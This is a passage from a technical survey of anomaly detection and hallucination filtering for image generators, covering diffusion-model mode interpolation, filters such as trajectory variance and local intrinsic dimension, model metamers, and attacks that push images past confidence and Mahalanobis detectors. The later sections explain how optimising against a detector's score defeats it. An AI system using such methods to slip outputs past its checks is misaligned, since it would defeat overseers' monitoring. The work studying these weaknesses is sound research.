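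A pair of datasets can also be much harder in one direction than in the other. EigenScore and DUO detect CIFAR-100 images among CIFAR-10 images fairly well, but have trouble with the reverse. CIFAR-100 is more varied, so a detector trained on its 100 classes is less likely to flag a photograph of a truck or a cat as anomalous.

Javid and colleagues trained detectors on records of simulated robots moving, and tested them on records from robots with a different level of skill. Random movements were easy to detect, with AUROCs of at least 0.997. But when the training records covered a range of skill and the test records came from one part of that range, the AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58. Although those test records differ from the training data as a group, each one resembles records the detector was trained on.

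### From one test to another

A detector that does well on one benchmark often does not do well on another, or even on the same benchmark with a different network. Mondal and colleagues tested ASH-S, a method that sets small activations to zero and rescales the rest before computing the energy, on ImageNet-1K against eight sets of outliers. With ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, its average AUROC was 0.903, the highest of the 12 methods they compared. With a vision transformer it was 0.185, which means the detector usually rated outliers as more ordinary than ordinary images. Softmax confidence, the oldest method, scored 0.763 with ResNet-50 and 0.774 with the transformer.

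Another method, Scale, shows a similar reversal. Wang and Xiao found it the strongest of their baselines on ImageNet-1K with convolutional networks, but in the Swin-T comparison from *Vendi Novelty Scores* it averages 0.711, below softmax confidence at 0.825.

Wang and Xiao tested a detector that compares an image's activations with those of training images from each category, then moves the activations towards the category they most resemble. This could help because ordinary images should have a nearby category to move to. They chose the rule and number of steps on ImageNet-1K, where the AUROC on held-out images rose from 0.718 to 0.729. When they applied the same rule to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-category version of ImageNet, the AUROC fell in all nine runs, by an average of 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points. Moving the activations raised the scores of outliers as well as ordinary images,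 and more pairs of an outlier and an ordinary image changed from the right order to the wrong one than the reverse.

They also prove that any change to a detector's score that raises its AUROC on some data must lower it on other data. Suppose the old score ranks object b as stranger than object a, and the new score does not. If a is the only ordinary object and b the only anomaly, the old AUROC is 1 and the new one is at most 0.5. Ignoring tied scores, a change that never lowers the AUROC must therefore leave every ranking the same, so it never raises the AUROC either. A detector can be better only for particular kinds of anomaly, which the designer has to choose, as with the background density in a likelihood ratio.

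Benchmarks partly determine which outliers designers use to tune a detector. Mondal and colleagues report that their method, which has seven adjustable settings, ranks in the top three of 21 methods on every OpenOOD data set and network they tried, and that no other method does. Following OpenOOD's rules, they tuned the settings with real outliers. For ImageNet-1K these came from OpenImage-O, which also supplies one of the three far test sets. For CIFAR-10 they came from Tiny ImageNet, which is one of the two near test sets. The result is therefore evidence that the method works on outliers of roughly the kind its designers expected, but weaker evidence that it would catch faults nobody anticipated.

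### Which collection, or which object?

A detector may also succeed by recognising where an image came from instead of what it shows, as DiffPath seems to do. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary images, it separated out Tiny ImageNet almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.993, but scored only 0.554 on CIFAR-100. Both test sets mostly show kinds of objects that are not in CIFAR-10. However, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same larger collection of tiny photographs, while the experimenters shrank the Tiny ImageNet pictures to match their size. DiffPath may be detecting traces of that resizing.

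*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) traces an inflated gain in outlier detection to this kind of confusion. One remedy is to take both groups of images from a single collection, as *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) does with ImageNet's validation set. This should remove many of the differences in cameras, cropping and file compression.

The problem is especially important for checking generated objects because every generated image differs in origin from the training photographs. A detector that responds to origin would flag sound and faulty images alike, much as the critic in the 2016 agenda could reject every generated screwdriver for its shade of paint. Even an AUROC of 0.99 between generated images and photographs would not show that the detector can find the faulty ones. To measure that, an experimenter would have to compare the detector's scores for faulty and sound outputs from the same generator.

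### Other people's photographs

In all of these image tests, the outliers are existing images, mostly photographs of real things. A house number differs from a photograph of a frog in its colours, edges, layout and subject, so a detector can use any of these differences to tell them apart. A generated hand with six fingers may match real hands in skin, lighting and pose, and differ only in the number of fingers. DUO's near-perfect separation of human faces from animal faces is therefore little evidence that it would detect a human face with a misplaced ear. The diffusion model inside such a detector might even have generated the misplaced ear, in which case it could restore the ear easily and the detector could miss the error.

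The photographers also weren't trying to get their pictures past a detector. GOOD's miss rate on those pictures averaged 17.7%. If a search produced faulty designs that passed independently at the same rate, there would be a 98% chance that at least one passed within 20 attempts, even if the search learned nothing from its failures. A search that could follow the gradient of the score would probably need fewer attempts. GOOD already computes this gradient to make its hens look stranger to the classifier, and following it in the opposite direction would make a strange hen look more ordinary.

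The hens with distorted combs and claws resemble a generator's faulty outputs more closely than anything in the standard test sets does. But Gao and colleagues used them only for training, and tested the detector on photographs of plants, animals, scenes and textures.

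## Experiments on image generators' own faulty outputs

An image generator's hallucinations, such as hands with six fingers, lie outside the support of the training data, the region where the data's density is more than negligible. Nobody can compute that density for photographs, so in practice people check the images by eye, for example by counting fingers.

### How a diffusion model fills gaps

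*Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) started this line of research. Its Simple Shapes data set consists of small black-and-white images with three columns. Each shape appears half the time, the triangle only in the first column, the square only in the second, and the pentagon only in the third. No training image can contain two shapes of the same kind, but about 5% of the images from a diffusion model trained on this data did.

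To find the cause, Aithal and colleagues trained a diffusion model to generate single numbers. The 50,000 training points came from three narrow bell curves centred on 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Some of the 100 million samples they drew from the model landed between the peaks. At 1.5, ten standard deviations from the nearest peaks, the true density is about 4 × 10⁻²² of its peak value, so 100 million draws from the true distribution would almost certainly include none near 1.5.

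A diffusion model learns the score, which is the gradient of the log density and points towards more probable objects. Its sampler follows the score as it removes the noise. Between the peaks at 1 and 2, the true score is approximately

s(x) = −(x − 1)/0.05² for x below 1.5, and −(x − 2)/0.05² for x above 1.5.

The true score is −180 at 1.45, a strong push back towards 1, and +180 at 1.55. Nearly all of the change happens over a distance of about 0.015. The trained network learned a gentler slope instead. A sample on that slope gets only a weak push either way and may still be there when sampling ends. When the researchers ran the sampler with the true score instead of the learned one, they saw no samples between the peaks.

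Mode interpolation is the generation of samples between modes, the peaks of the density. It became rarer with more training data and more steps. Moving the third peak from 3 to 4 also made samples between the second and third peaks much rarer than samples between the first and second, at 1 and 2. On a grid of 25 two-dimensional bell curves, the stray samples fell between nearest neighbours, not along the diagonals.

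Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues tested the explanation in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (2026) by deliberately making a network smoother. Penalising large weights flattened the learned score and produced more samples between the peaks, as did shrinking the training set. On Simple Shapes, a model trained on a quarter of the data made faulty images about 90% of the time, compared with 29.5% for one trained on all of it. The number of sampling steps made no clear difference in their tests on chessboard images.

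The explanation is less certain for images. Averaging the pixels of a picture with a square at the top and one with a square at the bottom would give two faint squares, but the model draws two solid ones. Aithal and colleagues therefore suggest that the interpolation happens among the network's inner activations. In a two-dimensional map of those activations, images with two squares lay between those with only a top square and those with only a bottom one. Such maps distort distances, so this evidence is only suggestive. They extend the explanation to hands by analogy. A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands against a white background produced some hands with six to eight fingers, none of them blurred or otherwise obviously broken.

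### Variance along the way

At every step, the network's output implies a prediction of the finished image, x̂₀. On the steep slope between two modes, a small change in the noisy image moves this prediction a long way, so the prediction keeps changing late in the process. The proposed anomaly score is the variance of the predictions between steps T₁ and T₂:

Hal(x) = (1/|T₂ − T₁|) Σᵢ (x̂₀⁽ⁱ⁾ − x̄₀)²,

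where x̄₀ is their average. Suppose five successive predictions for one sample are 1.02, 1.01, 1.01, 1.00 and 1.01, while those for another are 1.2, 1.7, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.6. The second sample's variance is 800 times as large. The score can also be computed for a finished image by adding noise again and recording the predictions.

| Generated data | Faulty samples removed | Good samples kept |
|---|---|---|
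| Three bell curves | 95% | 98% |
| Grid of 25 bell curves | 96% | 95% |
| Simple Shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

The best steps to watch varied by dataset. For the bell curves, Aithal and colleagues used the last 15 or 20 steps. For Simple Shapes, they used steps 850 to 700, counting down from 1,000, because the picture generally settles by step 700. The figures for hands come from 88 good and 40 faulty images that they labelled themselves. With only 40 faulty hands, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 65% to 90%.

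### What the filter lets through

Suppose the Simple Shapes model makes 1,000 images, of which 50 are faulty. On average, the filter flags 47.5 of the faulty images and 5% of the 950 good ones, which is another 47.5, so half of its flags are false. It keeps 902.5 good images and 2.5 faulty ones, which reduces the faulty share from 5% to about 0.28%. But each image has a 0.25% chance of being both faulty and unflagged, so the chance that at least one faulty image in 1,000 passes is 1 − 0.9975^1000, or about 92%.

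The results for hands are much worse. About 31% of the labelled hands were faulty. If that share is typical, 1,000 generated hands include about 312 faulty ones. The filter flags 250 of these along with 131 good ones, so about a third of the flags are false. Of the 619 hands that pass, 10% are faulty. The chance that at least one faulty hand passes is 48% for ten generated hands, and it is practically certain for 1,000.

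A filter like this is useful to someone who needs many images and can tolerate a few bad ones, but it would be a poor safeguard against a fault that must never occur. In an example from Aithal and colleagues, each generation of a model trains on the previous generation's output. Without a filter, stray samples accumulated, and after 20 generations the grid of 25 bell curves had almost merged into one. Filtering each generation's output slowed the decline.

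An operator can also respond to a flag by retrying with a different random seed. *Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models* (Betti, Baraldi and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that does this partway through generation to save time. It looks for a different fault, the omission of an object that the user requested. When a prompt named four objects, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew all four only 27% of the time. If attempts were independent and every prompt equally hard, 11 attempts would produce at least one complete image 97% of the time. In the paper's tests, 11 seeds per prompt did so 80% of the time. Some prompts evidently fail repeatedly, so retrying helps less than the average failure rate suggests. An image with three of the four objects can also be entirely ordinary, so a detector that sees only the image would have no basis for flagging it. The paper's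 detector also uses the prompt, and was trained on 45,000 generated images.

### Too many ways to vary

*Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a generated image changes when its starting noise changes slightly. The paper defines local manifold instability (LMI) as the total variance of G(x₁ + ε) over small random changes ε, where G turns starting noise x₁ into a finished image. LMI was estimated with 32 changes per image, each requiring a full run of the generator.

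LMI can be high for two reasons. For changes of standard deviation β, it is approximately

LMI(x₁) ≈ β² (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ_m²),

where m is the number of independent directions in which the finished image can vary, and each σ measures how strongly it varies in one of them. A large σ may be harmless, as when a hand can easily become wider or darker. A large m could mean that the model has invented a way for hands to vary, such as in the number of fingers.

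The number m is the image's local intrinsic dimension (LID), which a diffusion model can estimate from its own errors. The estimator adds a little noise to the image, has the network predict that noise, and takes the squared error, in units where the noise has variance 1 in each direction. Suppose all the training points lie along a straight wire in three-dimensional space. The network can predict the part of the noise that pushed a point off the wire, since it has learned where the wire is, but not the part along the wire, because the point could have started anywhere nearby on it. The expected squared error is therefore 1, the dimension of a wire, and for a flat sheet it would be 2.

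Sobieski and colleagues generated 128 hands, had an annotator mark the faulty ones, and compared the three scores. LMI was slightly better than trajectory variance, even though they had picked the best time window for trajectory variance. LID was clearly better than both, and the faulty hands had higher LID values, which fits the idea that the extra directions cause the faults. But LID's performance depended heavily on the noise level, and they had picked the best one.

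All three filters were weak on other data. The table gives their AUROCs and the results of a correction method discussed below.

| Data | Trajectory variance | LMI | LID | Faulty share, normal sampling | Faulty share, corrected sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal faces | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 6.9% | 5.9% |
| Human faces | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 8.2% | 4.2% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 37.3% | 10.2% |
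| Simple Shapes | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 25.8% | 9.4% |

The AUROC of 0.58 for trajectory variance on Simple Shapes is hard to reconcile with the earlier result, because a filter that removes 95% of faulty samples and keeps 95% of good ones must have an AUROC of at least 0.90. The two teams trained different networks, and Sobieski and colleagues used 250 sampling steps instead of 1,000. They also counted shapes in the wrong column as faults, and their model made faulty images about five times as often. Their best time window was much closer to the end of the sampling process. The 95% figures therefore probably depend a good deal on one model and one kind of fault.

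### When a low dimension is the warning sign

An earlier study appears to suggest the opposite. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) associate outliers with low LID. They were trying to explain why models trained on CIFAR-10 never generate house numbers, despite assigning them high likelihoods.

Their answer is that house numbers, like the uniform grey image, lie in a region with very little volume. For example, a model might produce points in three dimensions, nearly all of them from a thin sheet with a standard deviation of 1 in two directions and 10⁻⁷ in the third. One point in a million comes from a thin wire somewhere else, with a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 10⁻⁷ in the other two. The wire is so thin that the density at its centre is ten times that at the centre of the sheet, even though the model hardly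 ever produces a point there. House numbers correspond to the wire because they are simpler than the photographs in CIFAR-10. This also explains why the problem arises only when the outliers are simpler than the training data. Outliers that could vary in more ways would occupy so much volume that a model that gave them a high density would generate them.

Kamkari and colleagues accept an object only if its likelihood and its local intrinsic dimension (LID) are both high enough. For a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, adding the LID threshold raised the AUROC from 0.064 to 0.944 against house numbers and from 0.360 to 0.648 against celebrity faces. It did not worsen detection where likelihood alone already worked. These figures somewhat overstate practical performance because they use the best pair of thresholds for each false-positive rate, and finding that pair requires outliers.

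The two findings are compatible because the house numbers are real images that the model never produces, while the six-fingered hands are images it produces often. The volume argument says that a region with low LID can have high density but so little volume that it contributes almost nothing to the output. A generator's frequent mistakes must therefore come from regions with more volume, so one might expect those mistakes to have high LID.

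Together, the findings mean that neither high LID nor low LID alone can serve as a general anomaly score. A rule that flags only high values misses the house numbers, and the two-threshold rule misses a six-fingered hand whose likelihood is ordinary. A detector that flags both extremes would need to know the normal range for each kind of image. Sobieski and colleagues suspect that this is an obstacle for large generators trained on varied pictures. A good hand in front of an elaborate pattern may have the same LID as a hand with an extra finger in front of a plain wall.

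### Correcting the image during sampling

Instead of discarding faulty images, Sobieski and colleagues try to prevent them. Their method, Intrinsic Quenching, changes the score that the sampler follows:

s̃(x) = s(x) − λ ∇LID(x̂₀(x)).

The added term moves the sample towards images that can vary in fewer ways, and λ sets its strength. The correction applies only during a chosen part of the process, and only to samples whose estimated LID is above a threshold taken from the model's usual output.

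Two annotators judged the results for 128 starting points without being told which method had made which image. They marked 29.3% of the hands from normal sampling as faulty, compared with 9.0% of the corrected hands. They picked the corrected hands as among the best 68% of the time, and the ordinary ones 40% of the time. Each method's images always appeared in the same position on the screen, so the annotators could have learned to recognise the method. This probably explains little of the difference in faulty hands, because the difference is so large. With a second kind of generator, the drop was even larger, from 43.8% to 7.8%. On animal faces, however, the improvement was within the margin of error.

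The correction worked well on digits and Simple Shapes, where LID was a poor filter. This may be because a filter compares different images, some of which are naturally more complex than others, while the correction compares an image only with slightly altered versions of itself.

Lowering the LID is also a mild case of optimising against a detector. It did remove faults, according to people who looked at the images, but only when the correction was moderate and applied at the right time. When Sobieski and colleagues varied the settings, some choices made nearly all the hands faulty, and a fixed correction strength produced oversaturated colours and distorted shapes. On Stable Diffusion XL, a large general-purpose model, the correction reduced faulty hands from 77.1% to 53.1% in a test with 64 images. No single setting worked for every image, and although the researchers could correct individual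 cases by tuning the settings manually, that requires someone who can already see the fault.

### A floor under the density

Bhosale and colleagues try to make the learned score less smooth in the first place. They begin with a bound on the model's density p_θ at a point x outside the support. Let d be the distance from x to the nearest point of the support, C the lowest density the model gives to any point in the support, S the largest size of the learned score, and L the fastest rate at which the score can change with distance. Then

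p_θ(x) ≥ C · exp(−Sd − Ld²/2).

The proof follows the log density along a straight line from the support to x. The log density initially falls at a rate of at most S, and that rate can grow by at most L per unit of distance, so the total fall over a distance d is at most Sd + Ld²/2. For the bell curve centred on 1, the support can be taken as the centre, where the score is zero. The true score changes by 400 per unit of distance near the peak. If the learned score could change by only 40 per unit, the learned density at 1.5 would have to be at least e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, of the peak density, whereas the true figure is about 4 × 10⁻²².

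The bound gives less support for the remedy. It is a lower limit, so raising L allows the density outside the support to fall but doesn't force it to. The definition of S is also a problem because Bhosale and colleagues take the largest score anywhere in the region around the support, which means the density can't fall below C · exp(−Sd), whatever the value of L. The argument about smoothness works if S is the largest score on the support itself, which is all the proof needs.

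The training method Variance-Guided Score Modulation adds a penalty of the form 1/(‖J‖² + η), where J is the matrix of the score's rates of change and η is a small constant. The penalty is large when the score is too flat. J is too big to compute for images, so the method instead uses the variance that the network predicts at each denoising step, on the grounds that a small variance corresponds to a sharply curved density. The penalty is weighted more heavily in the late, low-noise steps.

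The reported reductions in faulty images reach about 25%, which appears to mean percentage points. On Simple Shapes, the faulty share of a standard diffusion model's images fell from 29.5% to 3.0%. For images of four playing cards, where the number of symbols has to match the card's value, it fell from 22.4% to 2.3%. The share of illegal chessboards fell less, from 71% to 56%. For hands, the standard model's faulty share fell from 23.3% to 5.2% in one experiment and from 11% to 5% in another. With a latent diffusion model, which works on compressed images, it fell only from 19.7% to 16.5%.

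### Fewer faults or more copies

A generator could avoid every fault by copying its training images. Its outputs would then fit only the narrowest possible concept, which the 2016 agenda rejected because it admits no new screwdrivers. Bhosale and colleagues account for copying by dividing a generator's outputs into hallucinated, memorised and generalised. An output that isn't hallucinated is memorised if it lies within a set distance of a training example, and generalised otherwise. Every output belongs to exactly one group, so if the hallucinated share falls, at least one of the other shares must rise.

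In theory, sharpening the score everywhere would remove a diffusion model's valid new images along with its faulty ones. The true score of the three bell curves produced no faults, but the true score for hands is unknown and has to be estimated from a finite set of photographs. The score that fits those photographs perfectly describes a distribution with a sharp peak at each one, so a sampler that follows it exactly will reproduce them. A diffusion model makes new images because it smooths over the gaps between its examples, and this smoothing produces both hands in new positions and hands with six fingers.

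Filtering can raise the share of copies even if the generator doesn't change, because copies look exactly like training data and are likely to pass. Suppose 1,000 outputs include 50 faulty images, 100 copies and 850 good new images. A filter that removes 95% of the faulty images and 5% of the new ones, but no copies, raises the share of copies from 10% to 11%. A stricter filter that removes all the faulty images and half of the new ones, but still no copies, raises it to 19%.

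The chessboards give the most direct evidence, because a program can check whether a board is legal and whether it appeared in training. There are at least 10⁴⁴ valid arrangements. Of 190,000 generated boards, the standard diffusion model made 60,842 that were both legal and new. Training the network to predict variances raised this to 69,950, and adding the smoothness penalty raised it to 77,421. Because the number of new legal boards rose by 27% overall, the reduction in illegal boards did not come simply from copying training boards.

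Sobieski and colleagues found that their correction slightly lowered the usual measures of diversity on hands. The difference almost disappeared when they measured only good hands, which suggests that the faulty hands had been inflating the diversity. But applying the correction to every sample on the grid of bell curves squeezed the outputs onto the peaks and removed nearly all of the normal variation. They also cite earlier research in which unusually low LID was a sign of memorised images, so lowering the LID carries a risk of copying. The threshold that exempts ordinary samples reduces that risk.

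Trajectory variance may involve the same trade-off. *When to Lock Attention* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses it to control a video editor and describes it as a measure of the diversity of the model's output. When the variance rises, the editor keeps the background closer to the source video and follows the text prompt more strictly. This is reasonable for a background that shouldn't change, but it would be a drawback for someone who wanted a new object.

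There is little evidence so far that moderate filtering or correction makes a generator copy its training images, but there are clear signs that excessive correction can make its output too uniform. An operator can check for this by counting new, valid outputs as well as faulty ones.

### Auditing samples one at a time

Without a rule checker, researchers use distances in a feature space to audit individual samples. The realism score, which Tuomas Kynkäänniemi and colleagues introduced in 2019, draws a sphere around each training image's features. The sphere's radius rᵢ is the distance to that image's k-th nearest neighbour in the training set. The score of a generated image x is

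R(x) = maxᵢ rᵢ / ‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖,

where φ is the feature map. A score of at least 1 means that x lies inside at least one sphere. The full method first discards the largest spheres, since they cover regions where the training data are sparse. If a training hand has a radius of 10 and a generated hand lies 8 away from it, the generated hand scores at least 1.25 and passes.

Ahmed Alaa and colleagues proposed two further audits in 2022. The first checks whether each generated sample falls inside the smallest region of feature space that holds a share α of the real data, such as 90%. A generator's α-precision is the share of its samples that do. The second audit, authenticity, is meant to detect copies. It compares a generated sample's distance to the nearest training image with the distance from that training image to its own nearest neighbour in the training set. The sample counts as a probable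 copy if the first distance is smaller, for example 2 against 6. The two audits complement each other, since a generator that copies everything does well on α-precision but badly on authenticity.

Bhosale and colleagues used two related measures on ImageNet, where no program can recognise every fault. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside spheres around real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall inside spheres around generated ones. With CLIP features, their method raised a latent diffusion model's precision from 0.56 to 0.68 and its recall from 0.41 to 0.51. Dynamic Guidance, a rival method that steers each sample towards its most probable category, had a precision of 0.75 but a recall of only 0.23, so it seems to avoid faults partly by leaving out much of the variety in the data.

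All of these audits depend on φ. If a six-fingered hand has nearly the same features as a five-fingered one in the training set, its realism score is high and it falls inside the α-region. The authenticity audit may even classify it as a copy. Results for Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard measure of image quality, suggest that this is a practical problem. FID compares the features that an image classifier computes for generated and real images, and lower is better. When Sobieski and colleagues cut the faulty hands by about two thirds, FID rose slightly, from 16.3 to 16.6. In the chess experiments, the share of illegal boards from the latent diffusion model fell from 11.7% to 9.3%, while FID rose from 29.2 to 34.7. FID is calculated for a whole batch, not for single images, but an audit that uses the same features for each image would probably miss the same faults.

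The chess program avoids this problem because it identifies each piece and applies explicit rules. It rejects a board with two white kings, even if the picture looks normal. But it can still accept a legal-looking position that could never arise in an actual game. It doesn't check for this because no practical method can decide it for every position.

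## Experiments on objects built to match the features a detector checks

A six-fingered hand passes an audit by accident, because the audit's features do not record the number of fingers. Other researchers have deliberately searched for images that make a network's features or scores look ordinary, and then checked what the images show. These experiments most closely resemble the screwdriver problem in the 2016 agenda.

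### Fooling images and ten defeated detectors

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) traces this research to Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune. In 2015 they used an evolutionary search to produce images that people could not recognise but that a trained network classified with high confidence. A detector that flags only low-confidence classifications will pass these "fooling images".

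One response was to add a separate detector to catch adversarial examples, such as the panda that a classifier took for a gibbon. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such detectors from seven recent papers. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attacker who did not know there was a detector. All ten failed against an attacker who knew everything about the detector. Five did not make the attack any harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped noticeably only on simple images.

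In one case the detector was a second neural network. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it caught 98% of adversarial examples when the adversary was unaware of it. When the adversary aimed to fool both networks, it succeeded every time, and the average size of the change to the image rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. On CIFAR-10, again with an unaware adversary, the detector caught 70% of adversarial examples but wrongly flagged 40% of ordinary images.

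Carlini and Wagner warn that the most obvious way to set up an attack often makes a detector look much stronger than it is, so a detector may pass a test only because the attack was weak.

These adversarial examples look normal to a person but are mislabeled, whereas the screwdriver problem concerns objects that are not screwdrivers but are classified as screwdrivers. The experiment still shows that a detector may do little to constrain a search that also optimizes for the detector's score.

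### Model metamers

In perception research, metamers are physically different stimuli that an observer cannot tell apart. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made the equivalent for artificial networks. A model metamer is an image or sound that produces nearly the same activations as a natural one at some stage of a network. They wanted to compare networks with human perception, but their method also directly tests a feature map. They take the activations at one stage as φ, generate an image with almost the same φ as a photograph of a bear, and ask people whether it is still a bear.

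The experimenters chose 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories. Each metamer started as random noise, and a search adjusted it until it produced the same activations in the network as the photograph, as nearly as possible. The search did not reward a strange appearance. The experimenters kept a metamer only if it matched its photograph better than chance on three measures, judged against a million random pairs of images, and the network gave both the same label. Participants saw each image for 0.3 seconds and picked one of the 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

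Metamers from most networks' early stages closely resembled the original photographs, and people recognised them. Recognition then declined from stage to stage and was near chance at the last stages, where many metamers looked like noise. In a laboratory pilot, people had recognised about 89% of natural photographs. The networks recognised the metamers as well as they recognised the photographs. This pattern appeared in all ten standard image networks in the first two experiments, which had 22 and 21 participants. It also appeared in networks trained without labels and in two speech networks, for which people chose a word from 793 possibilities.

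Each stage of these networks is computed from the one before, so an image that matches a photograph at one stage also matches it at every later stage. A Mahalanobis, nearest-neighbour or energy detector that uses those later activations gives the noise-like metamer nearly the same score as the photograph of the bear. Metamers generally differ from the photograph at earlier stages, so a detector that uses those stages might catch them.

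Some training methods produce better feature maps. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to label adversarial examples correctly, made metamers easier to recognise in every image network that Feather and colleagues tested, but late-stage metamers were still harder to recognise than photographs. Robustness to adversarial examples was a poor predictor of recognisability, since two modified versions of one network were about equally robust but one produced metamers that were much easier to recognise.

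### Large changes that leave the label alone

Borji requires each image to lie at least a set distance from a photograph while the classifier still gives it the original, correct label. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, a distance of 16 is about as large as the image content.

The attack targeted the classifier ResNet-18, a standard image network. Borji used VGG-11, a network with a different design that played no part in making the images, as an independent recogniser. A small group of people also tried to name the images. The detectors' thresholds were set to flag 5% of ordinary images.

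| Distance from the photograph | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 gives the original label | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-11 gives the original label | 93% | 96.5% | 80% | 64% | 48.5% |
| VGG-11, with random noise of the same size | 93% | 54% | 20% | 15% | 14.5% |
| Five people give the original label | 85% | 88% | 63% | 37% | 8% |
| Softmax confidence or energy raises a flag | – | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
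| Mahalanobis detector raises a flag | – | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At a distance of 16, the images look like coloured noise, but ResNet-18 labels them with a confidence of about 1. The confidence and energy detectors flag 5% of ordinary photographs but none of these images. By those scores, the noise looks more ordinary than the photographs. The confidence detector flagged 53% of the house numbers from SVHN, so a standard benchmark would have made it look much better.

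The Mahalanobis detector flagged every altered image, compared with 70% of the house numbers. A nearest-neighbour detector that also uses activations, but compares only their direction, flagged none of the images. When Borji repeated the experiment with a small vision transformer in place of ResNet-18, the Mahalanobis detector flagged at most half.

The next adversary aimed for a small Mahalanobis distance as well as the original label. Detection fell from 100% to 0%. The classifier still gave the original label to at least 99% of the images, which were still about 12 away from the photographs. A second Mahalanobis detector, fitted on separate data, also flagged none. The adversary therefore didn't need to know the detector's exact settings, although both detectors used activations from the same classifier. The attack failed only when the adversary weighted evasion so heavily that the images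 lost their original label.

Using more layers did not solve the problem. An adversary that targeted a detector on the last inner layer still set off a detector on an earlier layer 22% of the time. When it targeted both, every Mahalanobis-type detector in the comparison missed every image. One variant had seemed to resist the attack, catching every image, but its threshold came from the photographs Borji had used to fit it. Its false-positive rate on new photographs was 77%.

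Adversarial training did not help either. A ResNet-18 trained this way resisted 45% of small adversarial changes, but it did not change its label for any of the heavily altered images, and the adversary could evade its Mahalanobis detector just as completely.

### How much the human evidence supports

The human test was a pilot with five participants, who gave 260 usable answers. Only 12 of those answers concern altered images at a distance of 16, where the recognition rate was 8% (95% interval 0 to 25%). This is enough data to show a large gap between people and the classifier, but too little to show whether people, like VGG-11, find these images easier to recognise than random noise of the same size.

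The other evidence about recognisability comes from tests that used networks instead of human judges. CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, correctly named 24% of the most heavily altered CIFAR-10 images, where guessing would give 10%. It named 33% of larger photographs from ten ImageNet categories when they were altered in the same way, and 61% when random noise of the same size was added instead. On CIFAR-10, CLIP did worse with random noise. The classifiers in all these tests are small or old by current standards.

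The adaptive experiment measured how far the evading images were from the originals, but did not test whether people could recognise them. At a similar distance, people named only 9% of the images made without regard to the detector. That figure may not apply to the evading images, because moving an image's features back towards ordinary ones might also restore some of its ordinary appearance. The experiment still shows that a very large change to an image can go undetected.

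### Asking a second model

If an image is noise that happens to suit one classifier, another classifier may label it differently. That disagreement could be used to flag the image, much as KWIK learning and Rejectron abstain where plausible hypotheses differ.

Borji measured how often a second classifier gives an altered image its original label. The average was about 0.97 on MNIST, 0.36 on CIFAR-10 and 0.10 on ImageNet photographs. Flagging disagreement would therefore catch about 3%, 64% and 90% of the altered images. As the changes grew, the share of ImageNet photographs that kept their original label fell to 0.01 and then to zero.

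The 3% on MNIST may not be a failure. Borji argues that the altered digits are still broadly recognisable, which would leave little to flag. But the evidence is that the second classifier still recognises them, which is the same measurement as the 0.97. Without a test on people, the digits could equally be unreadable marks that both networks misread in the same way.

CIFAR-10 gives a better idea of how the flag would work in practice. At a distance of 16, VGG-11 disagrees with ResNet-18 on 51.5% of the altered images. It also disagrees on 7% of the ordinary photographs that ResNet-18 labels correctly, which would be false alarms. The two classifiers agree on the other 48.5% of the altered images, but people in the pilot could name only about 8% of the altered images. If the pilot's figure is roughly right, about 40% of the altered images passed the second classifier although people could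 not recognise them.

Adding a third classifier catches more of these images. At a distance of 12, VGG-11 agreed with the label on 50% of the images made for ResNet-18, and the vision transformer agreed on 25%, so a check that flags any image on which the three classifiers disagree would flag at least 75%. But the transformer labels only 83.2% of ordinary photographs correctly. Given the two networks' accuracies, it must disagree with ResNet-18 on at least 11% of the photographs that ResNet-18 labels correctly.

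Feather and colleagues found similar disagreement for metamers. Other networks generally failed to recognise the late-stage metamers of ResNet-50. Across 219 stages of many image networks, how often other networks recognised a stage's metamers, on average, closely tracked how often people did. Feather and colleagues suggest using other networks' recognition to screen for metamers that people would not recognise.

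Networks with related designs are probably less useful as independent checks. In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) grouped 80 image networks into 15 families by design and used each network to predict brain responses to photographs. They then made images whose predicted responses matched those for a photograph in every network of one family. Within that family, the remaining error averaged 9% of the typical squared difference between two unrelated photographs, compared with 41% in other families. This supports choosing different kinds of network, but it doesn't show that disagreement between them identifies faulty objects, because nobody tested whether people could recognise the images.

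### When the search targets several models

In Borji's tests, the only classifiers that disagreed were ones the adversary had not targeted, and Borji did not attack two classifiers at once. The closest precedent for such an attack is Carlini and Wagner's, which fooled both a classifier and a separate detector network every time with little extra difficulty. However, that detector had learned to spot adversarial examples, and requiring a second classifier to recognise the object could constrain the attack more.

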